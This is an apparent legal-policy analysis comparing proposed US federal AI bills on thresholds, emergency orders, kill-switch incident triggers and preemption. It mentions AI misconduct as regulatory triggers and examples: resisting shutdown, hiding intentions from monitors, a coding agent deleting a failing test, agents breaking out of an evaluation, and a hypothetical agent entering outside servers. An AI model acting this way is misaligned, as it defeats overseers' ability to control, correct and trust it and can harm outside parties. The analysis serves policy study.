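The FRONTIER Act addresses a weakness of the state laws, which place only basic duties on a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. The bill counts a developer as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spends $2 billion and earns $50 million a year would meet both thresholds, with three-year totals of $6 billion and $150 million, and would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need continuing assessments by a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization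 would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, which the Illinois audits do not do.

A laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the upper tiers however much it spent. Read literally, the definition of an affiliate may also leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, because it covers companies linked "through an intermediary". That is probably a drafting error, but it would matter to a company that had divided its spending among subsidiaries.

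The limit on revising the thresholds is a more serious problem. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and may raise them but not lower them. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds, even though such advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring similar models under the law.

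The Kill Switch Act would give officials far more discretion. DHS would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, and it could raise or lower the thresholds. Among other things, it would weigh the cost to small businesses against the need to cover work with national security implications. Because the bill uses the market price of cloud computing, its $100 million threshold would correspond to more operations as prices fell, as SB 1047's would have, but DHS could correct for this by rule.

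Unlike the state laws, the Kill Switch Act would also cover companies that operate models they did not train. A cloud company that earned enough from selling access to a laboratory's model would have to be able to shut that model down.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws, but the Secretary would still have to judge how likely such harm is.

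The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so a Secretary could argue that every model with a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm qualifies. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which seems to require that disaster be close, though judges usually follow Congress's definitions.

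The Secretary can act in two stages. The first is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer waits until day 10, the decision may come on day 40, and the order lapses on day 45 unless a final order has replaced it. If the developer asks on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the provisional order lapses by day 38. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

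At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules, which let agencies suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence", define it as enough information for a reasonable belief that something happened. If courts borrowed that meaning, Commerce would not have to prove that disaster was more likely than not. This lower standard is sensible for a short order but harder to defend for one that can last 90 days.

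Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would have to describe the dangerous circumstances and state the criteria for lifting it. Commerce would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria. The developer could also apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

However, the bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority under the act is unconstitutional. If Commerce withdrew a provisional order after 18 days, as it did with the June controls, there might never be a final order for a court to review. A developer that believed the Secretary was punishing it for its politics might not fit the exception, because it would be challenging the misuse of a valid power. By contrast, *Responsible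 Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, would have a regulator set safety standards first and keep emergency power, "subject to prompt judicial review", for threats the standards do not cover.

Courts would also review a final order leniently, setting it aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

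The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding. Publication is optional, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any. Requiring published tests could have made the Secretary's judgment more predictable.

Once issued, an order is harder to evade than the coverage trigger. It normally extends to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, even if they use little compute. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, but not an unconnected startup that distilled the model.

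The bill also makes this section the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out another improvised export order, but Commerce could get around the limit in two ways. It could cite a different reason, as it did with foreign military intelligence in June. It could also use export law against a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because neither the emergency power nor the clause limiting other powers applies to such models. The developer of a smaller model would then have fewer protections than the developer of a larger one.

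### The Kill Switch Act's incident trigger

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would not have to forecast anything. DHS, acting through its cybersecurity agency, could issue an order once it determined that one of these incidents had occurred:

- a system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended behavior by a system killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
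- a system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario.

The trigger's criteria for deaths and damage are nearly fixed, apart from questions of cause, but deciding whether a system hid an "intention" takes much more judgment.

The broadest category is loss of control, which the bill defines as a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not the behavior is risky. If someone asks a coding agent to repair a program and it deletes the failing test instead, one could say that it pursued the unintended goal of passing the test. Incidents like this are common, so DHS might have grounds for an order against almost any developer at almost any time. The main limit is that DHS's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which is a discretionary standard. The order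 might suspend one account, cut off a group of users or shut down the whole system.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The version introduced on July 23 has a drafting date of July 13, before Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) presents that attack as part of the background to the bill, but the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out of it, while OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of the test. The sponsors could settle the question by limiting the exclusion to events inside the test environment.

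The Kill Switch Act would not have helped Commerce in June, because bypassing Fable 5's safeguards was not a listed incident. It is also weak on ending an order, with no expiry date and no criteria for lifting one. The developer has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS then has five days to respond. No response counts as a refusal. The developer can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's civil maximum for each violation. Frazier's complaint that kill switch proposals leave their scope unclear still has some force, because the bill specifies who may issue an order but is much less specific about how severe an incident must be to justify a full shutdown.

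### A loss of control with no injuries

Suppose a laboratory has $6 billion in annual revenue from a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of compute. It has spent $12 billion on AI over three years. During ordinary programming work, one of its agents gets into outside servers without permission and works there for nine hours until staff stop it. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The state laws would require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

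Under the Great American AI Act draft, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if it harms nobody, so the laboratory would have 15 days to report it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could order an extra audit. The agent could stay online unless the government persuaded a court that the laboratory had violated the act and that an injunction was justified.

The FRONTIER Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after the laboratory has facts supporting a reasonable belief that a loss of control has occurred. The Under Secretary must review the report and, because the laboratory is a very large developer, could also require an assessment. If the assessors concluded that the model's safety measures were inadequate and that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without them.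 But the nine-hour escape would only be evidence of future risk, so the Secretary would have to argue that an agent that had evaded control once presented a material risk of mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The laboratory could reply that its staff had stopped the agent before it did much harm.

DHS would need less evidence to act under the Kill Switch Act. Because the agent had pursued a goal nobody intended, DHS would only have to establish what the agent did and choose a proportionate response. Disconnecting the company's agents for a few days would be easier to defend than shutting down its chatbot. But the laboratory would have 15 days to report the event, so the power to act quickly might be of little use unless DHS learned of the event another way.

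The power in the Senate negotiators' proposal would reportedly block a model's release, so it may not cover a model that is already on the market. The duty of care might still apply if the laboratory had designed the agent carelessly. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would have to argue that an agent already back under control posed a serious and immediate danger. They would have a stronger case if the laboratory could not explain how the agent had escaped.

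*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the FRONTIER Act for letting the government see many incidents but act only on large ones. Some of that difference is reasonable, but the bill offers little between an extra assessment and an emergency order. An emergency order could be narrow, but the Secretary would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk even to keep one agent off the internet for two days.

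### How much detail to leave to an agency

Much of each bill's effect would depend on rules that a federal agency has yet to write. Bullock (2026) makes the fullest case for this approach in *Congress Should Do Something*, a piece for the Institute for Law & AI about the Great American AI Act draft. He argues that serious regulation of advanced AI would have to come from the federal government and that building the necessary expertise takes years, so Congress should start before it knows exactly which rules it will need.

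Bullock uses audits as an example. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but it does not give the state explicit power to write more detailed rules. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors would compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements and revoke the licenses of those that approved everything. It could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Bullock points out that xAI complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

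Specialists can revise a testing protocol much faster than Congress can, which is a strong argument for delegating the content of safety duties. The argument is weaker if the agency does not want the job. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but still thinks it would help to have the legal powers in place before political pressure to use them grows.

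Bullock also objected that the June draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safety measures inadequate. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this. A developer must tell its assessors what it has done or plans to do about their recommendations, and the assessors then give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill's penalties apply if the developer fails to respond or misrepresents what it has done, but they do not clearly apply if it declines to make the changes. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap. Bullock advised Congress to make the enforcement power in the earlier draft explicit, because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general wording, and that advice applies here too.

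Supporters of lighter regulation worry that heavy federal requirements would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responds in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and bases coverage on substantial research spending. That is true of the bill's requirements for frameworks, audits and assessments. But the bill drops the June draft's $50 million revenue minimum for basic duties, so any developer above 10^26 operations, even one with no revenue, would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Few small companies can afford a training run of that size, though more will be able to as compute gets cheaper.

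Bullock's better reply is that the government will intervene whether or not Congress acts. Without a statute, officials will keep improvising with powers Congress designed for other purposes, as they did in June. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also warns against arbitrary intervention and calls for a mandatory review before release. Such a review would give developers a known procedure, but it would subject many more models to an official's judgment than an emergency power would.

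Safety groups have objected mainly to the loss of state laws that would come with a federal law. Roll Call (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that the June draft "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards". Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would have blocked too many state laws. The draft's ban on state rules for developing AI models would have expired after three years.

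The FRONTIER Act's ban covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the sponsors aimed this ban at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If the ban displaced those laws, it would also remove their coverage and incident triggers. Because the federal official could only raise the thresholds, bringing smaller models under these duties would then take another act of Congress. The ban does not clearly cover a state law that only lets a court halt a dangerous model, so states might keep the power to create intervention triggers but lose the reports they would use to decide when to intervene. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would instead let states adopt stronger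 protections.

Anthropic has circulated a lighter alternative, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A milder version of that criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would take away some of the government's freedom to improvise. But officials would gain a power clearly granted by Congress, and developers would know what an order must contain and when it must end.
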